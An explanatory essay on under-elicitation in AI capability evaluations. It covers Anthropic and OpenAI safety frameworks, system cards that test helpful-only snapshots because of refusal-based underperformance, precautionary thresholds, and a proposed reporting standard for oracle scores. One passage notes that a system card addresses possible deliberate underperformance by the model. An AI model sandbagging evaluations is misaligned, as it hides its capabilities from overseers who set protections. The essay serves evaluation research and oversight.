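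AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that call for stronger protections, and system cards, which report the tests of a particular model. In its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case that its models are risky. But it adds that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Choices such as how many attempts to give the model are therefore left to each assessment.

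An earlier version of the policy had a numerical margin, a "6x scaling buffer". Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict such buffers with confidence using its techniques. It also reported that some evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting", though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

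For the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model, including an earlier "helpful-only" version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Some tests on chemical and biological weapons were prone to "refusal-based underperformance", so several of the reported scores come from the helpful-only version. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The card also covers possible deliberate underperformance. Outside evaluators tested versions with and without the harmlessness training.

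Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It applied the protections meant for models that can, as it had for earlier models. It concluded that the model does not meet the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, but still restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the same treatment. These precautions are in effect an unquantified margin for under-elicitation.

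According to the 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's framework similarly treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and plans frequent tests that need few resources along with rarer, more rigorous ones. A failed test is rightly read as a lower bound, since the model might pass with a better prompt or more tries. But the commentary notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

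In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced, without waiting for proof, that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had said the company was treating all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

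When it is unclear whether a model has passed a threshold, it is sensible to act as if it has, because any error is then on the safer side. But outsiders can't tell from that decision how large the margin is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

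Public benchmarks show why the missing details matter. Kelly and colleagues list the number of tries and the level of reasoning effort for every score. On their strictest measure, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0 percent with minimal effort and 44.7 percent with high effort, so an evaluator who used only minimal effort would have missed most of what the model could do. Developers could give a rough idea of how much their own tests miss by publishing the score after each round of elicitation. If the last round still raised the score noticeably, the model can probably do more than the tests have shown.

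### A reporting standard for oracle estimates

An oracle score should always come with the output score on the same questions. Researchers should also report the following:

- The source and number of the candidates, with the temperature, because a larger or more varied pool raises the score and some kinds of candidate could never have reached a user.
- The spacing of the candidates, if they come from a single generation, because closer checkpoints catch more right answers that last only a moment.
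- The grader and its error rate, because a change in how a program extracts answers can create or hide a gap. Kelly and colleagues had a second model recheck the answers marked wrong, and it flagged about 3 percent as possibly right.
- A null baseline with the same number of tries, because guessing or sampling noise can account for much of a gap.
- The score of an answer-blind selector on the same candidates, because this is what someone without the answer key could get from them.
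- A score on fresh data for anything the researchers chose by its results, such as a stopping point, layer, prompt or model, because the winner's curse inflates the score on the data used to choose it.
- Intervals for both scores and for the gap, because many of these tests are small. With 150 questions, an oracle score of 45 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 37 to 53 percent. The calculation should resample whole questions, or whole families of related questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.
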